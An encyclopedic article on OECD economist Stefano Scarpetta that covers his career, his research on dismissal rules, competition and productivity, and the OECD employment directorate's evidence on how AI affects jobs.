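# Stefano Scarpetta: Labour Economist, OECD Employment Director and Chief Economist

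## Career from university to OECD Chief Economist

Stefano Scarpetta is an Italian labour economist who has been Chief Economist of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) since 1 April 2026. The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 member countries that collects data and advises governments. Scarpetta heads its Economics Department and speaks for its Secretary-General on economic questions. According to the OECD's *Chief Economist*, he is also the organisation's finance deputy in the G7 and G20, the two main groups of large economies. For the thirteen years before his appointment, he directed the OECD's work on employment, social policy, migration and health. Apart from four years at the World Bank, he has worked at the OECD since January 1991.

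### What the OECD does

OECD economists write for governments but have no governing power themselves. The organisation's permanent staff, the Secretariat, compile comparable statistics and write reports. Officials from member countries discuss the results in committees, and business and trade unions each have an advisory body that formally takes part in the process. According to the OECD's *How we work*, the organisation produces more than 500 major reports and country surveys a year and holds some 4,000 meetings and events.

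The OECD's legal powers are narrow. According to the organisation's guide to its legal instruments, the governing Council can adopt a Decision, which binds every member except those that abstain when it is adopted. It can also adopt a Recommendation, which has no legal force but commits governments politically to do their best to follow it. Members sometimes negotiate treaties at the OECD as well, such as the Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997. The staff in Paris cannot rewrite a country's dismissal rules or set its minimum wage. They can show a minister how the country compares with its neighbours and argue for a change, but the minister can ignore them.

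The most elaborate form of this persuasion is the Economic Survey, a report on a single country. A committee with representatives of every OECD government and the European Commission reviews each economy about every two years. According to the OECD, the Secretariat drafts the survey, two member countries act as lead examiners, senior officials from the country under review usually come to represent it, and the Secretariat then revises the text. The committee agrees the final version by consensus, which the OECD's Economics Department believes adds weight to the conclusions. Consensus also makes a survey poor evidence of what any one staff economist believes, which matters when assessing Scarpetta's own views because he has spent so much of his career supervising collective documents.

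Scarpetta has worked in both the OECD's Economics Department and its Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs (ELS, the employment directorate from here on). The Economics Department deals with whole economies and is best known for the Economic Outlook, published twice a year. The OECD describes the report as containing the department's projections of output, employment, government spending, prices and current balances for each member country. The employment directorate covers jobs, skills, social policy, migration and health, and publishes the yearly Employment Outlook on labour markets. The departments' subjects overlap, and a good deal of Scarpetta's early work on unemployment dates from his years in the Economics Department.

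### Training in three countries, and a first decade in Paris

Scarpetta studied in Italy, Britain and France. He received his laurea, the Italian university degree, with top honours from the University of Rome "La Sapienza" in April 1987, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Scarpetta, 2022). His thesis won two prizes, including a public finance award from an Italian ministry, and CIRIEC, a research centre on the public and social economy, published it in 1989. His publication list has one CIRIEC title for that year, a study of how to evaluate energy investments that includes an estimate of Italy's social discount rate (the rate at which a public planner marks down future benefits against present ones). So he seems to have begun in public finance and moved to labour markets later.

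Scarpetta then received a Master of Science in economics from the London School of Economics in June 1990. He received his doctorate in September 1997 from the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales (EHESS) in Paris, where he belonged to DELTA, a laboratory for theoretical and applied economics. By then he had been at the OECD for more than six years, and a senior economist for nearly three.

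He had arrived in January 1991 as a consultant in the directorate that deals with development aid. That September he moved to the employment directorate, which then also covered education. His division followed the labour markets of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where unemployment, officially almost unknown under central planning, was rising fast. He took part in OECD reviews of Hungary and Poland and led a project on why unemployment varied so much between regions within these countries. With Sandrine Cazes, he used records of individual workers in Bulgaria and Poland to study how people moved in and out of unemployment and how long they stayed unemployed.

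In January 1995 he became a senior economist in the Economics Department and stayed until September 2002. He led a team assessing how far governments had carried out the OECD Jobs Strategy, the labour market recommendations the organisation had issued in 1994. He was also lead author of a project on how social security systems affect early retirement. His last assignment there was a two-year study of why some rich countries were growing faster than others. The team looked at whole economies, then at industries, then at individual firms. The OECD's *Stefano Scarpetta*, a biography from his time as director, describes the study as the first such OECD work to include firm-level analysis, and as the origin of *Going for Growth*, the organisation's regular report on structural reform. Much of his later academic work also depends on firm-level data.

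### The World Bank, 2002 to 2006

In November 2002 Scarpetta moved to Washington to become labour market adviser and lead economist at the World Bank. He ran the labour market division of the Bank's Human Development Network, which had a budget of about $1 million and about $1.5 million more in trust funds for research and technical assistance. His staff studied how regulation and macroeconomic policy affect productivity and employment, and advised client governments that were preparing reforms. As adviser, he also coordinated work on labour markets, job creation and growth across the Bank.

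According to his biography at IZA, a network of labour economists that was based in Bonn for many years, he also contributed to the Bank's investment climate assessments, which are country studies of the conditions firms face when deciding whether to invest and hire. The *World Development Report 2005: A Better Investment Climate for Everyone*, published in September 2004, covers the same subject and is the best known of the three large reports he worked on there. IZA lists him among its leading authors, and his own CV names seven others.

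He edited the second report, on job opportunities in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, with Jan Rutkowski. It appeared in November 2005 and took him back to the region where he had started. The third, a book written with Carmen Pagès and Gaëlle Pierre on job creation in Latin America and the Caribbean, was not published until 2009, well after he had returned to Paris.

He came to know a wider range of countries during these years. OECD researchers studying dismissal rules can mostly assume that workers have contracts and that someone enforces them. In many of the Bank's client countries, a large part of the workforce has neither contracts nor enforcement. One of his papers from the period is about pilot surveys of informal work and social protection in Bulgaria and Colombia.

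### Back at the OECD

Scarpetta returned to the Economics Department in November 2006 as head of one of its country studies divisions. The division contributed to the department's forecasts and wrote the Economic Surveys of Denmark, Sweden, Portugal, Japan, Korea, Mexico and two countries outside the OECD, China and India. He held the post for only sixteen months, but it was closer to his current job than any of his other earlier posts, because it dealt with budgets, prices and growth as well as employment.

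In March 2008 he returned to the employment directorate to lead its Employment Analysis and Policy Division and edit the Employment Outlook. The editor plans each year's volume, supervises the people who draft its chapters and finalizes the text. Within months, the financial crisis had turned into a deep recession, and unemployment, especially among the young, became the directorate's most urgent subject.

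He became deputy director in July 2010. His CV, IZA and an OECD list of his posts from that year all give that date, though one OECD biography gives June. He probably became director in May 2013. IZA gives that date, and the OECD's page on his predecessor, *John Martin, Director, Directorate of Employment, Labour and Social Affairs*, notes that Martin retired that month and Scarpetta replaced him. Scarpetta's CV ends his time as deputy in May but starts his directorship in July, leaving June unaccounted for.

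### Thirteen years as director

In 2022 the directorate had about 180 staff. Its director leads the planning of the work programme, oversees the committees and expert groups attached to it, supervises the main reports before publication, and deals with ministers and the press. *Director*, the OECD's advertisement for Scarpetta's successor, describes the task as shaping the programme together with the member countries and in line with the Secretary-General's priorities.

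Each Employment Outlook opens with an editorial, and Scarpetta lists those from 2013 to 2022 among his own publications. The directorate's economists wrote the chapters. The editorials are therefore fair evidence of positions he took in public, but the chapters' findings are the directorate's, even though he approved them.

He also represented the OECD in the G7 and G20 as "sous-sherpa" for employment and social policy. A sherpa prepares a summit on a leader's behalf, and a sous-sherpa is a deputy with a particular brief. The OECD supplies data, reports and policy recommendations to the governments in both groups but is not a member of either, so its representative's influence depends on whether those governments' officials find the material useful.

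It is hard to establish how much influence he had. The OECD, his employer, says in its biography of him as director that his advice contributed to numerous policy reforms in member countries and beyond, but it identifies none of them. The claim is plausible for someone who spent thirteen years briefing labour ministers. Yet any national reform has many causes, and an international adviser can rarely show that a government would have acted differently without the advice.

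Outside the OECD, Scarpetta sat on the expert group on the annual increase in France's minimum wage from January 2011 to December 2016. In 2000 he had been a member of a research group on full employment at the council of economists advising the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin. He directed IZA's research programme on employment and development until February 2016 and taught applied macroeconomics to doctoral students in Lucca. He also chaired the World Economic Forum's council on employment, according to the Forum's *Stefano Scarpetta*. In 2022 he and Eugenio Occorsio published *Un mondo diviso* ("A divided world"), a book for general readers on how the West lost growth and social cohesion.

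### Chief Economist

The OECD (2026) announced in February 2026 that Scarpetta would become Chief Economist on 1 April. It emphasised his record in the employment directorate, including the Jobs Strategy and the directorate's growing capacity to assess how ageing, digitalisation and artificial intelligence affect labour markets and public services. His background differs from that of Álvaro Santos Pereira, whom the OECD (2024) had named to the same post from June 2024. Santos Pereira had been Portugal's economy and employment minister and then director of country studies in the OECD's Economics Department. Scarpetta has never held ministerial office and came from the employment directorate, though he had earlier spent about nine years in the Economics Department.

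In his new post, Scarpetta is responsible for inflation, public debt and the growth forecast instead of health and migration. In the G7 and G20, he now works on the finance side rather than on employment and social policy. He also accompanies the Secretary-General to the International Monetary and Financial Committee, the group of ministers and central bankers that advises the International Monetary Fund. He now speaks publicly about the economy as a whole. *Economista jefe de la OCDE*, an interview in the Costa Rican newspaper El Financiero, dates from his visit to the country for a forum on productivity.

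Scarpetta's department prepared the Economic Outlook of 4 December 2026, though its estimates are the OECD's rather than his personal forecasts. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026, up from the 2.9% it forecast in September, and by 3.3% in each of the next two years. It attributes part of this resilience to the boom in AI investment, and warns that households have been running down their savings and governments have been putting more strain on already stretched public finances. It estimates that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points if people and firms use it more widely and more intensively. Fewer than one person in ten now uses it every day, and most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganise their work around it. The same report finds no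 evidence so far that AI adoption has reduced overall employment.

The OECD advertised his old job as a three-year renewable appointment, took applications until 25 April 2026 and planned panel interviews for May and June. In late August, the European Commission's *Mark Pearson* (2026) still listed Pearson as acting director. Pearson, who is British, had been Scarpetta's deputy, and before that had run the OECD's social policy division and then its health division. By early December 2026, the OECD had not publicly announced a permanent successor.

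## Research on labour market rules, productivity and jobs

In most of his academic work, Scarpetta studies how regulation of dismissals, wages and competition between firms affects jobs and productivity. His most frequent subject is employment protection, the rules on dismissal and temporary contracts. In theory, these rules could raise unemployment, lower it or leave it much the same. If dismissing a worker is expensive, a firm keeps more people on during a recession, but it also hires fewer in the recovery because it may be unable to shed them later. In *Labour Market Reforms and Unemployment*, Scarpetta (1998) also mentioned possible benefits. Workers with secure jobs may cooperate more readily with changes in production, and employers have more reason to train people who are going to stay.

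In the 1990s, Scarpetta began studying how labour market rules affect productivity and jobs. He first used national averages and later turned to the records of individual firms.

### Comparing countries

Scarpetta's first large study of how labour market policies and institutions affect unemployment, *Assessing the Role of Labour Market Policies and Institutional Settings on Unemployment* (1996), linked generous unemployment benefits and strict employment protection to high unemployment and to slower adjustment after an economic shock. *Key lessons for labour market reforms* (Elmeskov, Martin and Scarpetta, 1998), written with two OECD colleagues, extended the analysis from 17 countries to 19 and covered 1983 to 1995.

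Both studies rely on regression. Each observation is one country in one year, and the 1998 equation has roughly this form:

unemployment rate = constant + (effect of each policy × level of that policy) + (effect of the cycle × output gap) + country effect + error

The regression estimates the effects of policies and the output gap that best fit the observed unemployment rates. The output gap, which is the difference between a country's actual output and its trend, accounts for booms and recessions. The policies include unemployment benefits, taxes on labour, employment protection, the structure of wage bargaining, and spending on active labour market programmes such as training and help with job search. If countries with strict dismissal rules have higher unemployment than countries with looser rules but similar benefits, taxes and bargaining, the regression attributes the difference to the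 dismissal rules.

The country effect stands for lasting, unmeasured national features. Elmeskov and colleagues treated it as random, which let them use differences between countries as well as changes within them. This assumes that the unmeasured features are unrelated to the policies. If Spain has both strict rules and some other, unrecorded cause of unemployment, the estimated effect of the rules can include the effect of that other cause.

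Elmeskov and colleagues found that more generous benefits were associated with higher unemployment. The elasticity was about 0.4, so a 10% higher benefit measure was associated with an unemployment rate about 4% higher (for example, 10.4% instead of 10%). Taxes on labour had a similar effect. Stricter employment protection was also associated with higher unemployment, more clearly than in the 1996 study, possibly because the newer index reflected recent changes in the law. The share of workers in unions made no difference by itself, and minimum wages had no statistically significant effect on total unemployment.

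Unemployment depended a good deal on how unions and employers bargained over wages. It was lower where they coordinated closely across the economy or where each firm set its own wages. It was highest in between, where separate industries bargained with little coordination. An industry's union is then strong enough to push up wages but has little reason to consider the effect on everyone else. The harm from employment protection and labour taxes appeared mainly in these intermediate countries, and neither had a statistically significant effect in the others.

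Some of the results depended on a few observations. Spending on active programmes seemed to have little effect until the authors left out Sweden, which spent four times the OECD average on them. They also removed nine country-years that had an unusually large influence on the estimates, including those for Finland during its deep slump of 1993 to 1995.

The policies also did a poor job of explaining past changes in structural unemployment, the part that does not come and go with the business cycle. In Ireland it fell by 2.1 percentage points, of which the measured reforms accounted for only 0.3. The paper acknowledged that its variables missed an important part of the changes. Structural unemployment had fallen in six countries in the 1990s: Australia, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their governments had reformed many areas at once, and the paper still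 urged others to do the same.

### The Jobs Strategy and its critics

Those reforms were part of the OECD Jobs Strategy of 1994. Scarpetta's list of its ten recommendations included letting wages reflect local conditions and individual skills, loosening job security rules that discouraged private hiring, and changing benefits that weakened the incentive to work. The recommendations also covered training, active labour market programmes, technology and competition between firms. The emphasis was on flexibility, but cutting protections was only part of the advice.

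Baker, Glyn and colleagues (2002) argued in *Labor Market Institutions and Unemployment* that the evidence could not support such sweeping recommendations. They compared six leading studies and found that the estimates varied widely. In the 1998 OECD study, an increase of one standard deviation in the strictness of employment protection was associated with 1.4 percentage points more unemployment. The British economist Stephen Nickell had found no effect using data from almost the same years. A later study by Nickell and others found a large effect, but it became statistically indistinguishable from zero when three years of data were added.

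Baker and colleagues then re-estimated Nickell's model with newer measures of the same institutions, and none of the six had a statistically significant effect. Three had the opposite sign from the one Nickell had reported. With data for 20 countries from 1960 to 1999, they found that employment protection had no systematic effect on unemployment. In the second half of the period, stricter protection was associated with slightly lower unemployment.

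They also raised the problem of reverse causation, since a government facing mass unemployment may make benefits more generous. The 1998 study had itself tested which tended to come first, and found signs that higher unemployment had led to higher benefits in Belgium, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The critics' own estimates are not very solid either. Their regression for the full forty years links more generous benefits to lower unemployment unless the benefits last a very long time, which is hard to believe. Their paper is therefore better evidence that the method is fragile than that dismissal rules are harmless. The underlying difficulty is that there are only about twenty countries and their laws change slowly, so using annual data adds many observations but little information about the effects of the law.

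The two sides agreed more about wage bargaining than the dispute suggests. Baker and colleagues found that coordinated bargaining was the institution most consistently associated with low unemployment, and complained that the OECD hardly mentioned it in its advice. Scarpetta had reported the same benefit in 1996 and 1998. He was also more guarded about employment protection than the Jobs Strategy. He wrote in his 1998 paper that there was less consensus on the overall effect of such protection on employment and unemployment than on its tendency to lengthen spells without work.

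The OECD reassessed the evidence in 2006, while Scarpetta was at the World Bank. Its economists re-estimated the regressions and reported which findings held up under different specifications. High benefits and high labour taxes were still associated with higher unemployment, and coordinated bargaining with lower unemployment. Employment protection no longer had a clear effect on overall unemployment. The economists also examined employment among women, young people and older workers, since a country can have low unemployment because many people have given up looking for work. The revised Jobs Strategy of that year accepted that more than one model could succeed. Some countries had high employment with light regulation and modest benefits, while others combined generous benefits with coordinated bargaining and extensive help for the unemployed.

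The OECD issued the third version of its Jobs Strategy in 2018, when Scarpetta was director of the employment directorate. It gives job quality and inclusiveness the same standing as the number of jobs. Job quality means earnings, security and the working environment, and inclusiveness means that disadvantaged groups share in the opportunities. Flexibility remains a goal, but the strategy argues that countries pursuing all these aims do better than those that concentrate on flexibility. It also favours coordinated wage bargaining, a considerable change from 1994 that brought the OECD's advice closer to the results of Scarpetta's early regressions. The strategy does not show how much of the change was due to him.

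### Competition and productivity

Scarpetta also studied rules that restrict competition between firms, such as barriers to entering an industry. *Regulation, productivity and growth* (Nicoletti and Scarpetta, 2003) used a large new dataset on these rules. Every OECD country had liberalised, but from different starting points and at different speeds, so their regulations had become more dissimilar in relative terms. The countries' growth rates had diverged in a matching pattern.

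In their main test, Nicoletti and Scarpetta followed manufacturing and service industries, rather than whole economies, over two decades. As they explained in the working-paper version, they concentrated on multifactor productivity, the output not explained by the amount of labour and capital a firm uses. In manufacturing, liberalisation brought larger gains the further a country was behind the technological leader. They suggested that barriers to entry slow the spread of existing technology because established firms feel less pressure to adopt it and new high-tech firms cannot enter the market. They thought this could help explain why parts of continental Europe had fallen behind in industries that make or use information technology.

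Causation could again run the other way, since governments may find it easier to open markets when their firms are already doing well. But that alone would not explain why the gains were largest in industries that had fallen behind, which makes the productivity study more persuasive than a simple comparison of national growth rates. The study still cannot show whether existing firms within an industry improved or better firms took business from worse ones.

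### Records of individual firms

To separate these possibilities, Scarpetta needed data on firms. With Eric Bartelsman and John Haltiwanger, he helped assemble comparable statistics from business registers, tax and social security records, and company surveys. These records are usually confidential, so the team sent the same computer code to experts in each country who had access to them. The experts ran the code and returned the industry statistics.

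Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Scarpetta (2013), in *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity*, used these data to measure allocative efficiency, the degree to which the more productive firms in an industry are also the larger ones. They took their method from the economists Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes, who had developed it to study American telecommunications equipment makers. An industry's productivity, weighted by the size of its firms, splits into two parts:

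industry productivity = simple average across firms + sum over firms of (share − average share) × (productivity − average productivity)

If an industry has two firms with productivities of 10 and 20, and each employs half the workers, the industry's productivity is 15, the same as the simple average. If the weaker firm instead employs 20% of the workers and the stronger firm 80%, the industry's productivity is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18. Neither firm has become more productive, so the extra 3 comes entirely from the distribution of workers between them. The second part of the formula gives the same number: (0.2 − 0.5) × (10 − 15) + (0.8 − 0.5) × (20 − 15) = 1.5 + 1.5.

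Bartelsman and colleagues applied this formula to the logarithm of revenue per worker in manufacturing. In the United States the second part averaged 0.51, or about 50 log points. They described this as productivity 50% higher than if workers were spread across firms at random, though an exact conversion from logarithms gives about 65%. They put Western Europe at 20 to 30 log points, with the United Kingdom lower. In Romania and Slovenia the figure was close to zero, so large firms there were hardly more productive than small ones.

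| Country | Allocative efficiency, 1993–2001 average | Change from 1993–96 to 1997–2001 | Consumption in the model (United States = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.51 | +0.09 | 1.00 |
| Netherlands | 0.30 | +0.11 | 0.97 |
| Germany | 0.28 | +0.14 | 0.97 |
| France | 0.24 | not available | 0.96 |
| Hungary | 0.16 | +0.18 | 0.93 |
| United Kingdom | 0.15 | +0.06 | 0.93 |
| Slovenia | 0.04 | +0.16 | 0.89 |
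| Romania | −0.03 | +0.25 | 0.88 |

*Figures from Bartelsman and colleagues. The American change compares 1992 with 1997, and the French data cover only the early 1990s.*

The figures rose fastest in the three countries leaving central planning. Planners had often favoured large enterprises regardless of performance, and market reforms allowed better firms to grow as the favoured ones shrank. The British figure is less certain, because a later round of data put it at about 0.35, more than twice the number in the table.

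The last column comes from a model in which each firm has its own productivity and its own "distortion", which works like a tax or subsidy on the firm's revenue. An entrepreneur pays to start a firm, learns its productivity and distortion, and closes it if it cannot cover its fixed costs. Distortions leave some firms too small and others too large, and they let some unproductive firms survive while some productive ones close.

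Bartelsman and colleagues assumed that the United States had no distortions and adjusted those of every other country until the model reproduced that country's allocative efficiency. The model produced the low European figures only when burdens were heavier on more productive firms rather than random, as can happen when officials enforce rules mainly against large and successful businesses. In the model, the distortions reduce consumption, compared with the United States, by 3% to 7% in the Western European countries and by 7% to 12% in the former planned economies.

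These losses are much less certain than the measurements they come from. The authors tuned the model to match allocative efficiency, so that match does not test the model. They did not tune it to match the spread of labour productivity between firms, and there the model's spread fell far short of the actual one in Hungary and Romania. They also assumed that all countries shared the same technology and market structure, so that distortions explained every difference, and called this "obviously a heroic assumption". The model does not identify the distortions, which might be dismissal rules, taxes, corruption or favours for well-connected firms, so a government cannot use the study to decide which of its laws to change.

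### Job reallocation

Another study with firm data looked directly at dismissal rules and job reallocation, which is the sum of jobs created and destroyed across firms in a period, as a share of employment. If, in an industry with 1,000 jobs, growing firms add 80 and shrinking firms cut 60, employment rises by 2% but job reallocation is 14%. This reallocation is how workers move from less productive firms to more productive ones.

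Standard theory predicts less job reallocation where dismissal is difficult. *Cross country differences in job reallocation* (Haltiwanger, Scarpetta and Schweiger, 2014) pointed out that simple comparisons between countries do not show this. One reason is that national statistics count firms and jobs differently, and another is that countries differ in many ways besides their labour law. The three economists therefore built comparable data for 16 industrial and emerging economies, broken down by industry and firm size. In the 2008 version, Haltiwanger and colleagues found that industry and especially firm size explained a large part of the variation in job flows, but considerable differences between countries remained.

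To find out whether regulation affected job reallocation, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Some kinds of business need to adjust their workforce often, whatever the country, because demand or technology changes quickly. Strict dismissal rules should interfere much more with these businesses than with stable ones. The researchers measured the gap in job reallocation between volatile and stable businesses within each country, then compared that gap between countries with strict and lenient rules. This comparison cancels out national peculiarities that affect all businesses equally, such as an unusual way of counting jobs.

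Haltiwanger and colleagues found strong evidence that strict hiring and firing rules slow job reallocation. The effect was greater in medium-sized and large firms, probably because many small firms are exempt from the rules or can avoid them more easily. This evidence on dismissal rules is firmer than the unemployment regressions of the 1990s, but narrower in scope. Slower reallocation may hold back productivity, but it also means fewer people lose their jobs, and the study does not measure whether total employment rises or falls. It also relies on the assumption that an industry which needs frequent adjustment in one country needs it in the others.

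### A legal threshold

Exemptions for small firms also allow a different kind of test. If stricter dismissal rules begin at the sixteenth employee, for example, a firm with 15 workers and a firm with 16 are otherwise much alike, since they operate in the same country and face similar customers and taxes. If their behaviour differs abruptly at the limit, the rule is the most likely reason. To test this, economists use a regression discontinuity design. They plot an outcome against firm size, fit a line on each side of the limit, and measure the jump between the two lines at the limit.

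Scarpetta used the method with Alexander Hijzen and Leopoldo Mondauto in a 2017 article in *Labour Economics*, which IZA lists as *The Impact of Employment Protection on Temporary Employment*. They studied Italy, where a firm with more than 15 employees could have to take back a worker it had dismissed unfairly, while a smaller firm could pay compensation instead. Firms just above the limit used more temporary contracts and had higher staff turnover than firms just below it. The law was meant to make jobs secure, but it had led some employers to offer less secure ones. Scarpetta had written in 1998 that strict rules might encourage employers to use atypical contracts, but the national data available then were not good enough to test this properly.

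The Italian comparison supports a causal reading better than the cross-country regressions because it needs far weaker assumptions. The researchers need only assume that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the 15-worker limit, which they can partly check, whereas the regressions require measuring everything that distinguishes countries such as Italy and Denmark. However, other legal obligations may begin at the same size. Some employers may also deliberately stop at 15 workers to avoid the rule, so that firms on either side of the limit differ in their willingness to grow. An unusual cluster of firms just below the limit would be a warning sign of this.

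Even a reliable result applies only to firms near the limit. A company with 2,000 employees has a personnel department and lawyers, and it may handle a dismissal dispute differently from a workshop with 16. The comparison also does not measure what would have happened if Italy had removed the rule for every firm at once, because wages and hiring would then have changed throughout the labour market, including in the small firms that served as the comparison group.

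## The employment directorate's evidence on AI and work

The directorate's work on AI grew out of older research on how many jobs machines could do. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Economists writing for the OECD thought the figure was too high because it treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. A bookkeeper who spends half the week advising clients is harder to replace than one who only enters figures. In 2016, *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* accounted for differences in the tasks people do and put only 9% of jobs in 21 countries at high risk. Two years later, Nedelkoska and Quintini used a finer breakdown of occupations in *Automation, skills use and training* and estimated 14%. All three estimates rest on much the same expert judgements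 about what machines could do, so most of the gap between 9% and 47% comes from how the researchers counted.

Lane and Saint-Martin (2021) then reviewed the literature on AI itself for the directorate in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on the labour market*. They treated AI as a general purpose technology, one that can spread through most of the economy as electricity did. The OECD also held a series of conferences on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills, and in early 2022 it surveyed employers and workers. Much of this material went into the July 2023 Employment Outlook, whose theme was AI.

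In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, the Outlook's chapter on employment, Green (2023) explained why theory alone cannot settle whether AI will reduce the number of jobs. His example is a warehouse where AI moves the shelves to the workers who pick the goods. The warehouse needs fewer pickers, which is the displacement effect. If it passes the savings on in lower prices and orders increase, it hires more packers and forklift drivers, which is the productivity effect. Maintaining and improving the moving shelves also creates new work, which is the reinstatement effect. Whether employment rises or falls depends on how large each effect is.

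The studies Green reviewed found no significant fall in total employment from AI. Only two tried to separate displacement from the productivity effect, and both found that displacement was stronger. One, on American job advertisements, found that firms more exposed to AI advertised fewer jobs that did not require AI skills. Green warned that nearly all this evidence predated generative AI, which writes text and computer code.

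### Expert ratings and the 27% estimate

The best-known estimate in the 2023 Outlook is that occupations at the highest risk of automation account for about 27% of employment in OECD countries. It comes from Lassébie and Quintini's 2022 paper, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*.

1. In 2021 they asked AI researchers to rate how far machines could perform each of 98 skills and abilities. The ratings covered robotics and other technologies as well as AI.
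2. They took the importance of each skill in each occupation from O*NET, an American government database of nearly 1,000 occupations.
3. They gave each occupation a score from 0 to 5, the average rating of its skills weighted by their importance.
4. They ranked the occupations by score, took the top quarter as those at highest risk, and added up the share of workers in them in each country, using employment data for 2019.

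The third step amounts to this formula:

automation risk = sum over skills of (importance × rating) ÷ sum over skills of importance

If a job needed only three skills, with importance 5, 3 and 2, and the experts rated them 4, 1 and 2, its score would be (20 + 3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 2.7.

Many reports gave a different definition. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ, for example, described the highest-risk jobs as those using more than 25 of the 100 skills that experts thought easy to automate. This conflicts with Lassébie and Quintini's finding that between 18% and 27% of the skills required in the highest-risk occupations were highly automatable, which puts some of those occupations below a quarter. The notes to Green's chapter define the highest-risk jobs as the top quarter of occupations.

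The 27% is a poor measure of how much work machines can do, because it depends on how occupations rank against each other. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the top quarter would contain 25% of workers however advanced the technology was. If the experts had rated every skill one point higher, the ranking and the 27% would have stayed the same. The figure is more useful for comparing countries. The share was highest in Hungary, the Slovak Republic and the Czech Republic, and lowest in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden, largely because some countries have more manufacturing and routine work than others.

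It is also not a forecast of job losses. Lassébie and Quintini concluded that even the highest-risk jobs would not disappear completely, since most of the skills they require remain hard to automate. The 2016 paper had given three more reasons for caution. Cost, law and custom slow firms' adoption of new technology, workers can switch to other tasks, and the technology creates demand for labour elsewhere.

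Automation risk also differs from exposure to AI, which measures how much a job's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Managers, business professionals and engineers were among the most exposed, yet high-skilled occupations had the lowest automation risk because they also required abilities that machines lacked. Automation risk was highest in construction, farming, fishing and forestry, followed by production and transport. But the experts gave their ratings in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, so some skills they considered safe from automation may no longer be.

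### The 2022 surveys

In early 2022, the first OECD AI Surveys asked 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms about the effects of AI in their own workplaces. The surveys covered manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *The impact of AI on the workplace*, Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) found that workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effects on performance and working conditions. Four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed their work more, according to the OECD's *Using AI in the workplace*.

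They were less confident about keeping their jobs. Three in five workers feared losing their job to AI within ten years, RTÉ reported. Only about 20% were very or extremely worried, according to BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023), so the larger figure presumably includes people with only mild concerns. Most employers using AI said it had not changed how many people they employed. Slightly more reported a decrease than an increase, but the difference was not statistically significant.

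Some employers also used AI to collect data on their staff. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that among workers who knew of such data collection, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform because of it. More than half in each sector worried about their privacy. TRENDS MENA, a Middle Eastern business publication, quoted a 2023 OECD warning that automation could lower the pay of workers left with "a diminished share of tasks". The surveys could not show whether pay had fallen.

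Lane, Williams and Broecke also found better outcomes where employers had trained workers to use AI or consulted them about it. The OECD has cited this result in support of social dialogue, the consultation and bargaining between employers, workers' representatives and governments. But the result is a correlation, and a company that consults its staff about AI may well treat them better in other ways, so its workers might have been happier with AI even without the consultation.

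The surveys also have more basic limits. Workers judged their own performance, and nobody checked their answers against output. The surveys covered only people in work, so they missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another. Manufacturing and finance are also unusual industries, with large firms and long experience of automation. Because the fieldwork came before ChatGPT, a bank employee who reported using AI in 2022 was probably thinking of something like a fraud detection system. The answers are good evidence of how early adopters and their staff felt about an earlier generation of AI.

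### The 2026 surveys

The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with new questionnaires, more industries, over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers. It presented the results on 1 December 2026 in a policy brief, *The employment impact of AI*. The brief's online summary gives the number of countries as 14, but the OECD's page on the surveys lists 13. In two of those, Belgium and Poland, the OECD surveyed only workers, so the employer results would come from 11 countries. Canada and France took part in 2022 but are not on the new list, so a change between the two rounds may partly reflect the change of countries and industries.

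The brief appeared eight months after Scarpetta left the directorate. It found no widespread displacement of workers by AI. Among employers using AI, 39% had increased their headcount over the previous year and 11% had reduced it, according to *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) ("AI rarely leads to layoffs"), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant. Among employers not using AI, 12% had reduced their headcount.

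These figures cover changes in headcount for any reason. Growing firms have more money to spend on new technology and may have adopted AI because they were growing, so the 39% does not show that AI created jobs. The almost identical shares of shrinking firms, 11% and 12%, suggest that adopters were not cutting staff more often than other firms. But these raw percentages could hide some harm from AI if adopters are larger or in faster-growing industries.

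The OECD therefore also asked firms whose headcount had changed what part AI had played. Few said it had played a major role in reductions. Of those that did, 38% had frozen hiring without layoffs, 28% had laid people off without a freeze, and 31% had done both. In the same group, 47% said beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. These percentages are less certain than the headline results because they come from a small group of firms.

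The OECD concluded that AI appears to pose a greater risk to early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people working for large employers. Workers were more pessimistic than employers. Kommersant reported that 8% of workers knew of job cuts at their employer because of AI, and 16% seriously feared losing their own job to it within a year. Young people and those without secondary education were more likely to have this fear. Of the employers already using AI, 71% expected it to have no effect on their headcount over the same period.

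### What happened inside firms

The surveys measure how many firms changed their headcount but not, in much detail, how managers decided, so the directorate's evidence on those decisions comes from case studies. A second paper, Milanez's *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), covers nearly 100 cases in manufacturing and finance in eight countries, using interviews with people who had introduced or managed AI in their firms. She found that firms had more often reorganised jobs than eliminated them, moving people towards tasks that humans still did better.

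In one case, a Canadian maker of car parts bought AI software to cut custom metal moulds. The firm reported large productivity gains and needed fewer people as a result, but it reduced its workforce gradually through planned retirements. In a survey the following year, its managers could truthfully have said they had laid nobody off.

Firms also kept staff because they could not be sure that the software would work as well as promised, and they would need experienced people if it did not. Low-skilled workers were often in the weakest position, because firms found them hardest to retrain or move to other work when machines took over their tasks. Those who stayed often had less tedious and safer jobs, though some reported working more intensively.

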